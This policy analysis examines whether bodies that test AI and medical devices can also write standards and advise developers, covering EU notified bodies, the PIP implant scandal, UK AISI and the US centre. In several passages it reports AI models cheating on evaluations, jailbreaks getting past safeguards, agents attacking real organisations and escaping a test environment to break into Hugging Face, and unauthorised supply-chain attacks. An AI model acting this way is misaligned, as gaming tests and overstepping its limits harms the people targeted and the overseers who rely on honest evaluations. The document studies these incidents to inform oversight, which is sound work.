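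Several of BSI's requests would have brought notified bodies more work and given the public more protection. According to BSI, the Commission's proposal would have stopped notified bodies from examining the data behind AI in medical devices and similar products, so bias and gaps in the data might have gone undetected. The final regulation kept the power to examine data. BSI also wanted notified bodies to have a firm role in assessing systems built on general-purpose models. The proposal used only the phrase "may entrust" for the AI Office giving them work, while the final text uses "shall". BSI opposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on the standards being ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council and Parliament both rejected that condition and chose fixed dates.

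This overlap does not prove that BSI influenced the legislators, and BSI did not get everything it wanted. It wanted a flexible timetable for its own designation but got a deadline. It also asked legislators to leave the list of covered product laws unchanged, but they moved machinery to a part of the list where most of the Act does not apply directly.

In its paper, BSI also asked authorities to treat designation under the AI Act as an extension of existing designations, arguing that notified bodies had already proved their independence. It accepted that they should have to show new skills, since earlier checks on a medical device body had covered its staff's knowledge of devices but not of AI. BSI was therefore asking for closer checks on its customers and lighter ones on itself. It may well be right about the data, but legislators should also hear that argument from someone who doesn't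 earn money from the tests.

### The PIP breast implant scandal

The best-known failure of a notified body concerned breast implants. In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German testing group TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. PIP needed a notified body's approval of that system to sell its implants in the EU. From about 2001 it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. After reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. The authorities stopped sales, and PIP went into liquidation.

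By then 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. In December 2011 the French government recommended removing them as a precaution. An EU scientific committee later confirmed that PIP implants ruptured more often than others, but found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than another ruptured silicone implant. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

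The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required TÜV Rheinland to approve PIP's quality system and audit it periodically. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. The directive allowed unannounced visits but did not require them, and TÜV Rheinland announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel. After breast implants moved into the highest risk class in 2003, a notified body also had to examine the design file, but PIP's files described the approved gel.

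Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court added that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

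French courts disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable to more than 1,600 women, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court, in a separate case, ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about €60 million to some 20,000 women as a first instalment. France's highest civil court quashed the Aix judgment in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the court of appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Litigation then continued over which women could claim and for which years.

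The EU tightened its law in response. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes them compulsory at least once every five years and requires tests on samples. For the riskiest devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought matches the number of devices it made. Such a check could have exposed PIP. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help to assess notified bodies before a country designates them.

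Narrow duties explain most of the failure. Even an honest auditor will rarely catch a lying company if it announces its visits and reads only the files it receives. Advice doesn't seem to have played a part. The women argued that TÜV Rheinland had checked too little, not that it had helped design the implants, so a ban on consultancy would not have protected them. Fees probably made the problem worse. PIP chose its notified body, and one that insisted on surprise visits and laboratory tests would have cost more and been less welcome than one that did the legal minimum. But the courts did not have to decide whether money had influenced the auditors, so this remains a plausible guess.

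The AI Act has strict rules on advice and less strict ones on inspection, but the problem at PIP was inspection, not advice. Unlike Turnstile, AI in a medical device also falls under the tougher device rules. For a system like Turnstile, the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. The company could submit a carefully trained version for assessment and then run a cheaper one in the stadium. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but a dishonest company would not report the change.

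### When a public authority acts as the notified body

If a system like Turnstile were sold to a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, its maker could not choose a commercial notified body to assess it. Under Article 43, a market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, would do the assessment instead. This is usually a data protection authority for police systems, and it is the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions. The rule applies only when the system needs an outside assessment, and a maker that has applied all the harmonised standards can still assess the system itself.

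Such an authority does not compete for clients, so it has less reason to please the maker. But it also supervises the system after approving it. If the police version of Turnstile began flagging innocent people, the authority would have to investigate its own assessment as well as the maker.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies also worried that new powers for the AI Office might interfere with independent supervision of the EU's own institutions. The final regulation left the European Data Protection Supervisor to supervise those institutions' AI systems.

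### The AI Office writes, advises and enforces

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is free to advise the companies it polices.

The office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts led the drafting, and model developers took part. The Commission then judged the code adequate. The Digital Omnibus rules out the presumption of compliance that Araujo and colleagues had expected. Companies may still rely on the code to show how they comply, and the Commission must take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

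The office has also helped companies follow the code. In 2025 the Commission announced that, for the first year, it would work with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment and treat them as acting in good faith. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes supervision during that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

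The office is also involved in the standards for high-risk systems. Five officials from its compliance unit attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers and explain the law to the experts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from the office, reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. The Commission plans to assess the finished standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants. Some of the officials who advised the drafters may therefore help decide whether the standards are good enough.

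The Digital Omnibus brings advice and enforcement closer together by letting the office run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies can develop and test AI systems before they sell them. Under the AI Act, a company that sticks to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act. This is fair to the company, but it also means that if the office gave bad guidance, it could not fine the company for following it.

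The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could even recall a model "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

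The office used these powers quickly despite the cooperative first year. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler found them more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on requests to the two companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. A tester anxious to protect its relationship with the companies might have accepted those documents. But requesting information is the mildest of the office's powers, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

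The AI Office does not depend on fees from the companies it supervises. For the AI systems under its supervision, it can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which gives it a slight reason to be strict. If it is lenient, the more likely reasons are that it wants its code to succeed, that it needs the companies' cooperation, or that the Commission also wants Europe to adopt more AI. Outsiders will be able to check part of its record, because when it closes a case about one of these systems, fines the company or accepts binding commitments from it, it must publish the decision and name the company, which CAICT seldom does.

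## What did the early testing agreements with AI developers provide?

Because the American and British institutes cannot demand access to unreleased models, they test them under agreements with the developers.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test new systems before release, partly with outside experts, but they did not promise to let a government do the testing. At the Bletchley summit that November, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

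The British institute gained access to models slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not let it test their models before release. A month later the institute said it had tested a frontier model before release, but didn't name it. It also described "real engagement" from the companies and promised to share more later.

The US centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. The centre also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

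On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson described both partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day.

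Officials soon told the centre to take its announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order, according to a source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The order, which President Trump signed in June, gave the centre no role.

### What is public about the American terms

| Subject | What NIST has made public | What its announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
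| Timing | The centre tests models before and after release | How many days it gets before release |
| Models | It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased | Which models it tested, and whether a company may withhold one |
| Safeguards | Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Who decides whether to supply them |
| Testers | Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings | Which agencies see which results |
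| Feedback | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" | What the centre recommended, and what the companies did about it |
| Publication | Nothing | Whether a company may comment on a report, delay it or stop it |

The last row matters most for judging leniency. If companies can stop a report, the published reports will tend to be those the companies find acceptable. The reports are better evidence if companies can only correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be left out. NIST also did not explain what it had changed in the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, so the new terms could concern anything from the choice of tests to the handling of results.

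### From first access to the final report

The British institute has been more open about its methods, which it described in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Suppose the company behind Heron offers the model for testing four weeks before release. By then the institute's staff have chosen the tasks and scoring rules, had colleagues review them and drafted the outline of the report, because a release date leaves little time for checking. They give the company and the exercise code names so that few people outside the team know which model they are testing.

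The company then provides the version of Heron it plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to explain an attack may still be able to explain it, and a determined user may later find a way past the refusal. UK AISI therefore wants to measure the ability and the safeguard separately. It also asks to switch other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks).

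Company staff meet the testers before and during the work to explain how to get the best performance out of Heron and to share the results of the company's own tests. This help is valuable because testers who use a model poorly will underestimate what it can do. But the testers also depend on the company to be honest about which methods work best.

UK AISI chooses the tests. In 2024 it prioritised testing whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, harm society or act on their own, and how strong their safeguards were. It begins with automated tests, such as sets of questions whose answers another model marks against experts' guidelines. These tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.

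If the results are worrying or surprising, testers move on to a second stage. They adapt their methods to Heron, invent new attacks and bring in some outside experts, which takes another one to two weeks. A third stage is for big jumps in ability or alarming findings from the second stage. It can take several weeks and involves much more expert work, sometimes including a trial that compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

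If Heron needed all three stages one after another, the testers would probably still be working when the four weeks ran out. The shortage of time is therefore worst for the models that worry them most. UK AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier version similar to the final one, but it acknowledged that nobody had precisely defined "similar". A company could also change a model's safeguards in the last week and make part of the evaluation out of date.

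The institute aims to report back to the company before release. The report should contain enough detail for the company to fix a weakness, but not so much that it could train its next model on the tests. To prevent such training, UK AISI also wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. Its account of the procedure includes no formal stage for the company to comment on a draft, and no rule about who decides what to publish or when.

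### The joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024 the US centre and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. They measured both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

Many of the hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The US centre tested o1 on 40 public challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent of them, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The best earlier model solved 35 per cent. Anyone can repeat a test that uses public challenges, but a model may have seen the solutions during training.

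The American testers also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed for that purpose. In most cases, the model gave answers it should have withheld. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Both reports came out after the models did. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. The companies had the findings before release, but at first, customers had to decide without them whether to use the models. The Sonnet result also shows that a bad finding could have little effect. It did not delay the release, possibly because jailbreaks were a known weakness of every leading model at the time.

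### Claude Mythos Preview and later tests

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Marta Granados Hernández, who holds a fellowship from Google, wrote in an article for the think tank CEPA that UK AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week.

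UK AISI tested models with capture-the-flag challenges and longer simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the long simulations, a 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the test could not establish whether the model could break into a well-protected organisation. Granados Hernández describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

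A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the simulations, AISI reported on its blog. In July, UK AISI and the US centre jointly found that Kimi K3, from a Chinese company that was not part of the American agreements, was weaker at hacking than the leading closed American models. Even before the US centre stopped publishing research, it had not released most of its own results on models from its five American partners.

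These published findings give little evidence of whether the testers are lenient, because a company may not mind a report that its model is very good at hacking. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the leading developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". Publishing findings about weak safeguards or bad behaviour would be stronger evidence of a tester's independence.

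UK AISI has published a finding that OpenAI probably did not welcome, even though the institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill for early access. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.

The institute has also published problems with its own work. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Other research showed that standard limits on computing power changed how capable the models appeared. Then AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in that incident,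 and described changes to its security. UK AISI disclosed the incident even though it could make companies more cautious about giving access, because a developer that lends out a model without its safeguards has to trust the tester to contain it.

### When the tester helps with the repair

GPT-5 is the clearest example of testing turning into advice. According to CEPA, before the model's release in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. OpenAI gave a more modest account that September, saying the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules, and some to further training of the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

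In 2025 the US centre also found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. A published evaluation would have reached users much later and also exposed the weaknesses to attackers.

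Companies say they value this help. When Microsoft signed its agreements in May 2026, it planned to apply the lessons "directly into how we design, test, and deploy AI", Cybersecurity Dive reported. UK AISI's advice also goes beyond individual models. It has tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, and in October 2026 it set out the technical practices that it thinks developers most urgently need, which it plans to develop with industry. If developers adopt those practices and UK AISI tests whether they work, it will come close to holding all three roles of standards writer, tester and adviser, although it cannot make the practices binding.

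### Can a verifier also be a partner?

UK AISI described itself in 2024 as both an independent source of verification and a "constructive partner" to developers. These roles are compatible. Testers start by looking for a way past a safeguard, whether they want to check it or improve it. A company that expects useful advice has a reason to share its model, and the public benefits if the company fixes a weakness before release instead of learning about it afterwards.

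UK AISI also does not certify models, because it considered the science too young to give confident assurances that a system was safe. This avoids the danger of a friendly tester handing out certificates, and a company cannot advertise a grade of "excellent" as CAICT's clients can. But the institute wants agreed thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer would have to take certain precautions. Once everybody knows the threshold for help with cyberattacks, a result just below it will work much like a pass, even without a certificate.

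A body that both advises developers and verifies their models has to decide how much to disclose. Developers benefit most from knowing exactly how an attack worked, but the body needs to keep some attacks secret for the next test. UK AISI recognised this problem in 2024 and was still working out how much to share.

They also conflict over what the public learns. If UK AISI finds twelve weaknesses in Heron and the company repairs them, a report could describe the model before or after the repairs. A report on the repaired version would tell users what they are getting, but it would hide how much the company had missed in its own testing, which a minister deciding whether to regulate the company would want to know. A report could cover both versions, with the date of each test, with little extra work.

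The institute bases its claim to independence partly on having no conflict of interest. That is fair regarding fees, but like Heron's testers, the institute has a stake in any repair it recommends. It also wants to be invited to test the next model.

### Has a result ever delayed a release?

Several models changed or were released late after a government became involved, but GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent are the only ones with a documented link between a tester's finding and a change. OpenAI fixed both without any known delay.

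Anthropic decided on its own to restrict Mythos Preview, not because of UK AISI's evaluation. But the evaluation may have made the decision more credible to outsiders, who would otherwise have had to rely on the company's own claim that its model was so capable.

The American government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive over two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline worldwide. Unnamed "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The dates come from *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a campaign group that is suing the government for documents.

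According to the filing, officials had never before used export-control powers in this way. The filing does not link the suspension to any result from the US centre, so the case shows that the government can stop a model but not that a test led it to do so.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to waiting for a government test. OpenAI showed the models to federal agencies before their planned launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy then asked the company to release them first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to making such requests "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

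The US centre then tested the models, a source told Axios on 8 July (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. UK AISI recommends this kind of close contact. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public, and said that government leaders had given it a green light. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries that led to many changes, Fortune (2026) reported.

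The short delay and the list of changes are weak evidence that testing worked, because the White House made its request before the centre had finished testing, and nobody has published the results. The changes could have fixed dangerous weaknesses, or they could have concerned who got access and when. A technical problem found by the centre would be a good reason to wait, but two cabinet secretaries took part in the talks, and outsiders cannot tell how far technical problems or politics caused the delay.

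Late access is easier to identify than refusal, because a company does not have to announce that it has withheld a model from testers. The missing tests after Bletchley are the best-documented example. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test some models, when they had previously had months. The report was not only about the government institutes, but companies facing the same competition have the same reason to hurry the institutes.

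### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The June executive order promised a voluntary framework with 30-day reviews, which was meant to make such testing more regular. Some of those involved had wanted a mandatory one. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, secured both the voluntary approach and a shorter testing period than others had proposed, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

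Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the White House finished it in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials had good reason to consult developers, who know a great deal about testing their models. But the companies helped to shape the rules under which the government would test their own models, and the public saw neither the draft nor the comments.

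The order classified only the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but the White House has kept the rest of the framework private too. An unnamed White House official told Axios that officials were not going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents on 4 August, citing people the White House had briefed. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

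Officials also encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the result more accurate, since the government tests nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves less time for repairs. UK AISI's idea of testing an earlier version would allow more time for repairs but make the result less accurate. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's first two stages of testing, but probably not for all three.

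OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended a White House meeting about the framework in August and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller developers outside the meeting were unhappy because they could not see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners who would get early access to the most powerful models. They had to guess whether the rules would apply to them, while the invited companies could prepare.

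Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis in August, and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Two weeks later, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the government's first release of records, 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The two sides then agreed on terms for releasing more.

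By early November the White House cyber office had declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The largest developers support the framework, but without those documents outsiders cannot check what it requires or whether officials apply it equally.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is in practice. The export-control bureau had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models weeks before the framework took shape. A company thinking of declining a 30-day review would have to consider whether officials might use the same power against it.

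## Does combining the roles make evaluation faster or better?

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and the companies that build these models can usually pay them more than a government can. Defenders of combining the roles point to this shortage. If one body employs the experts, the same people can run a test, write down what they learned and tell the company how to fix any faults, whereas three separate bodies would each have to hire their own experts.

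*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, most of them American, for products such as aircraft, company accounts and medical software. The researchers advised AI safety institutes to build expertise by auditing advanced models themselves, and to spread it through shared tools and training. A jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this. They did not measure how well the nine systems worked, so their advice rests more on reasoning than on results. Fort made a similar case for standards, arguing that institutes that test models learn things standards writers need to know and can offer their guidance for free, whereas the big international standards bodies get part of their income from selling theirs.

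Defenders of combining the roles also expect that testers will learn which requirements they can measure, that the body will use test results to correct faulty standards, and that companies will share more with a body that helps them. Some of these expectations can be checked against examples.

### Inspect and its users

UK AISI released Inspect, free software for testing language models, in spring 2024. A tester writes the tasks, chooses how to score the answers and can then run the same test on many models. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests that November. In 2025 it added tools for building sandboxes, computer environments where an AI agent can act without reaching outside systems. In 2026 it released Inspect Scout, which helps testers search records of what a model did.

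Other testers adopted Inspect. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, replaced its own platform, Vivaria, with it. The US centre, in its advice on preventing cheating, suggests Inspect's sandbox as a way to control which websites a model can visit. One institute's experience therefore saved work for several others, as the defenders predict.

But Inspect is weak evidence for combining all three roles. UK AISI does not set standards, and Inspect would work just as well if the institute had never advised a company. Independent groups have also built such tools. Vivaria is one example, and the research group EleutherAI had published a widely used testing program years before Inspect. UK AISI's advantages were probably a large budget to maintain the software and no commercial product to promote, which made Inspect easier for others to rely on.

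### From a study of cheating to guidance on testing

The US centre's work on cheating is a better test of the argument, because the centre both tests models and writes guidance. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by Hamin and Edelman in late 2025, describes how the centre used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests. A model was counted as cheating when it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had built it.

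Most of the rates were low. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by looking up answers or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3 per cent of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, they looked up later versions of the code in at least 0.1 per cent of runs and disabled the checks in 0.2 per cent. The rate was higher on the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models were supposed to attack a server through a particular known flaw. In at least 4.8 per cent of runs, they succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead.

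The centre learned which rules it could enforce by trying to enforce them. It then changed its tests, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains. It took its coding tests offline and limited its hacking tests to software downloads and approved websites. The old CVE-Bench prompt had forbidden models to look up further details of the flaw, which seemed to rule out downloading the target's source code, although human researchers often do that. Under the new prompt, models may use the source code but not published attack code, and they fail if they don't use the specified flaw. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from the centre's search tool.

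In January 2026 the centre published draft guidance on automated tests, which it said reflected its experience of testing frontier models with leading American developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* does not single out the cheating study, but the same unit produced both within about two months. That is quick. A separate standards body would first have had to obtain the test records or persuade the testers to write up their findings.

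An independent evaluator could have made the discovery, and several did so earlier. According to NIST's *Background* to the study, METR had seen models altering tests and scoring code in January 2025. Scale AI, a company that tests models and sells data to their developers, caught models looking up answers. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the tests, scores fell by about 15 per cent. Users of SWE-bench Verified found another loophole.

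Independent evaluators lack NIST's standing, but they can still get their findings into its guidance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered the centre new research on how reliably AI agents perform. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, answered an earlier NIST request about the security of agents. Evaluators can also publish their own guidance. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing institutes, referred readers to a METR protocol alongside NIST's draft.

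Combining the roles therefore probably let the centre use its own records more directly in its guidance, but the knowledge did not depend on combining them. The corrections are also weak evidence of whether the centre is lenient. Cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is, so a developer worried about a high danger score would welcome a test that catches the cheating.

### Do companies share more with a body that helps them?

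Good examples are harder to find for the claim that companies give testers access in return for help. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, which shows that companies value help, but not that they would have refused access to a tester who offered none. After the Bletchley summit, most leading developers kept UK AISI waiting for months, even though it offered free expert testing.

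Private testers have also had early access. METR, then called ARC Evals and part of another organisation, examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, when neither government institute existed. METR has also published a protocol and advised developers on their safety policies, so it does much of what a combined public body does, though without official standing. A company can therefore get useful advice from its tester without involving the government, and a tester independent of the government may still combine the three roles.

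Writing standards could also help a government body get access to a company's model, because the company may cooperate in the hope of influencing future rules. The government would learn more about the model, but the company would expect something in return.

### How long does each place take?

The table shows how long after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 each of the main bodies published its first test programme, test results or finished set of requirements. It leaves out drafts.

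| Body | What it does | First output | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Writes, tests and advises | Safety benchmark, April 2024 | 17 |
| UK AISI | Tests and advises | Test results, May 2024 | 18 |
| US centre | Helps write, tests and advises | Joint test report, November 2024 | 24 |
| EU AI Office | Oversees codes, tests and advises | Code of practice, July 2025 | 32 |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write standards | No AI Act standard by July 2026 | Over 43 |

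The body that only writes standards was clearly the slowest. Among the others, those with more roles were not consistently faster. CAICT, which has all three roles, finished only a month ahead of UK AISI. UK AISI and its American counterpart started in the same month, but UK AISI, which had far more money, published results six months sooner.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, NIST, NSA and CISA had published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. They include limiting agents' network access to an approved list, which the US centre had already done in its own hacking tests. The advice appears to draw on that testing, although such lists were ordinary cybersecurity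 practice long before AI agents.

Three months is fast, but the work had started earlier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people met on 14 May, two months before the break-in, to discuss AI incidents. The practices recommend that companies score the severity of incidents but leave a common scoring system to future work. So even when testers help write the practices, a requirement can be published before there is an agreed way to measure it.

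The same centre can be slow. Its guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models were first drafted in July 2024 and were in a second draft in January 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). UK AISI had described its trials with human participants by October 2024, but the American guidance on measuring uplift, the difference a model makes in such trials, was not published in draft until November 2026. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) remain open until 22 February 2027.

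Britain's quickest recent response came after agents in one of UK AISI's tests attacked real targets. The institute disclosed the incident in summer 2026 and published its supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. It may have begun building the test before the incident, but it did not have to wait for anyone else to approve a standard.

Six companies had completed tests of AI-controlled machines at China's CAICT before the standard for those tests appeared. This is the clearest case where combining the roles saved time, since an outside laboratory would probably have had to wait for the standard. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that China was still developing concrete ways to prevent and warn of risks from advanced AI, which CAICT's combination of roles had not produced by November 2025.

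### Late standards and missing authorities in Europe

The European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was law. CEN and CENELEC were to have them ready by August 2025, but the date slipped to 2026, according to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to save time by letting some drafts skip the formal vote that normally follows a public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip the vote if its enquiry was positive, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version, so a standard could be published with known objections.

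Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists where the drafts stood in July 2026:

- The quality management standard had passed a formal vote despite the shortcut, and publication was due that summer.
- Drafts on taxonomy, cybersecurity, risk management and logging were out for public consultation.
- The committee was working through comments on computer vision before another vote.
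- Drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and public consultation on them was due to start in September.

Even after publication, each standard still needs the Commission's acceptance.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months. In the recitals, the European Union blamed both late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

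A country without a notifying authority cannot designate notified bodies under the AI Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name one, along with a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026 only 9 of the 27 had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had taken some steps, and 6 had named neither. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports concern that the delays will hold up medical devices that use AI. The postponement gives countries time to catch up, but it could make the shortage worse. BSI, which has a business interest in an early start, warned that uncertainty about the dates would discourage testing firms from investing in staff and skills.

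Europe has had such a shortage before. After the PIP scandal, notified bodies for medical devices had to qualify again under the stricter Medical Devices Regulation, and only 36 had done so when the Commission proposed more time in January 2023. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 certificates under the old law were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. To keep devices on the market, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

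The separation of roles does not explain this queue, because the old law also barred notified bodies from designing the devices they assessed and had no comparable queue. The new law required more evidence from manufacturers and more checks from notified bodies, while reducing the number of bodies allowed to do those checks. A single public agency would also have needed more assessors.

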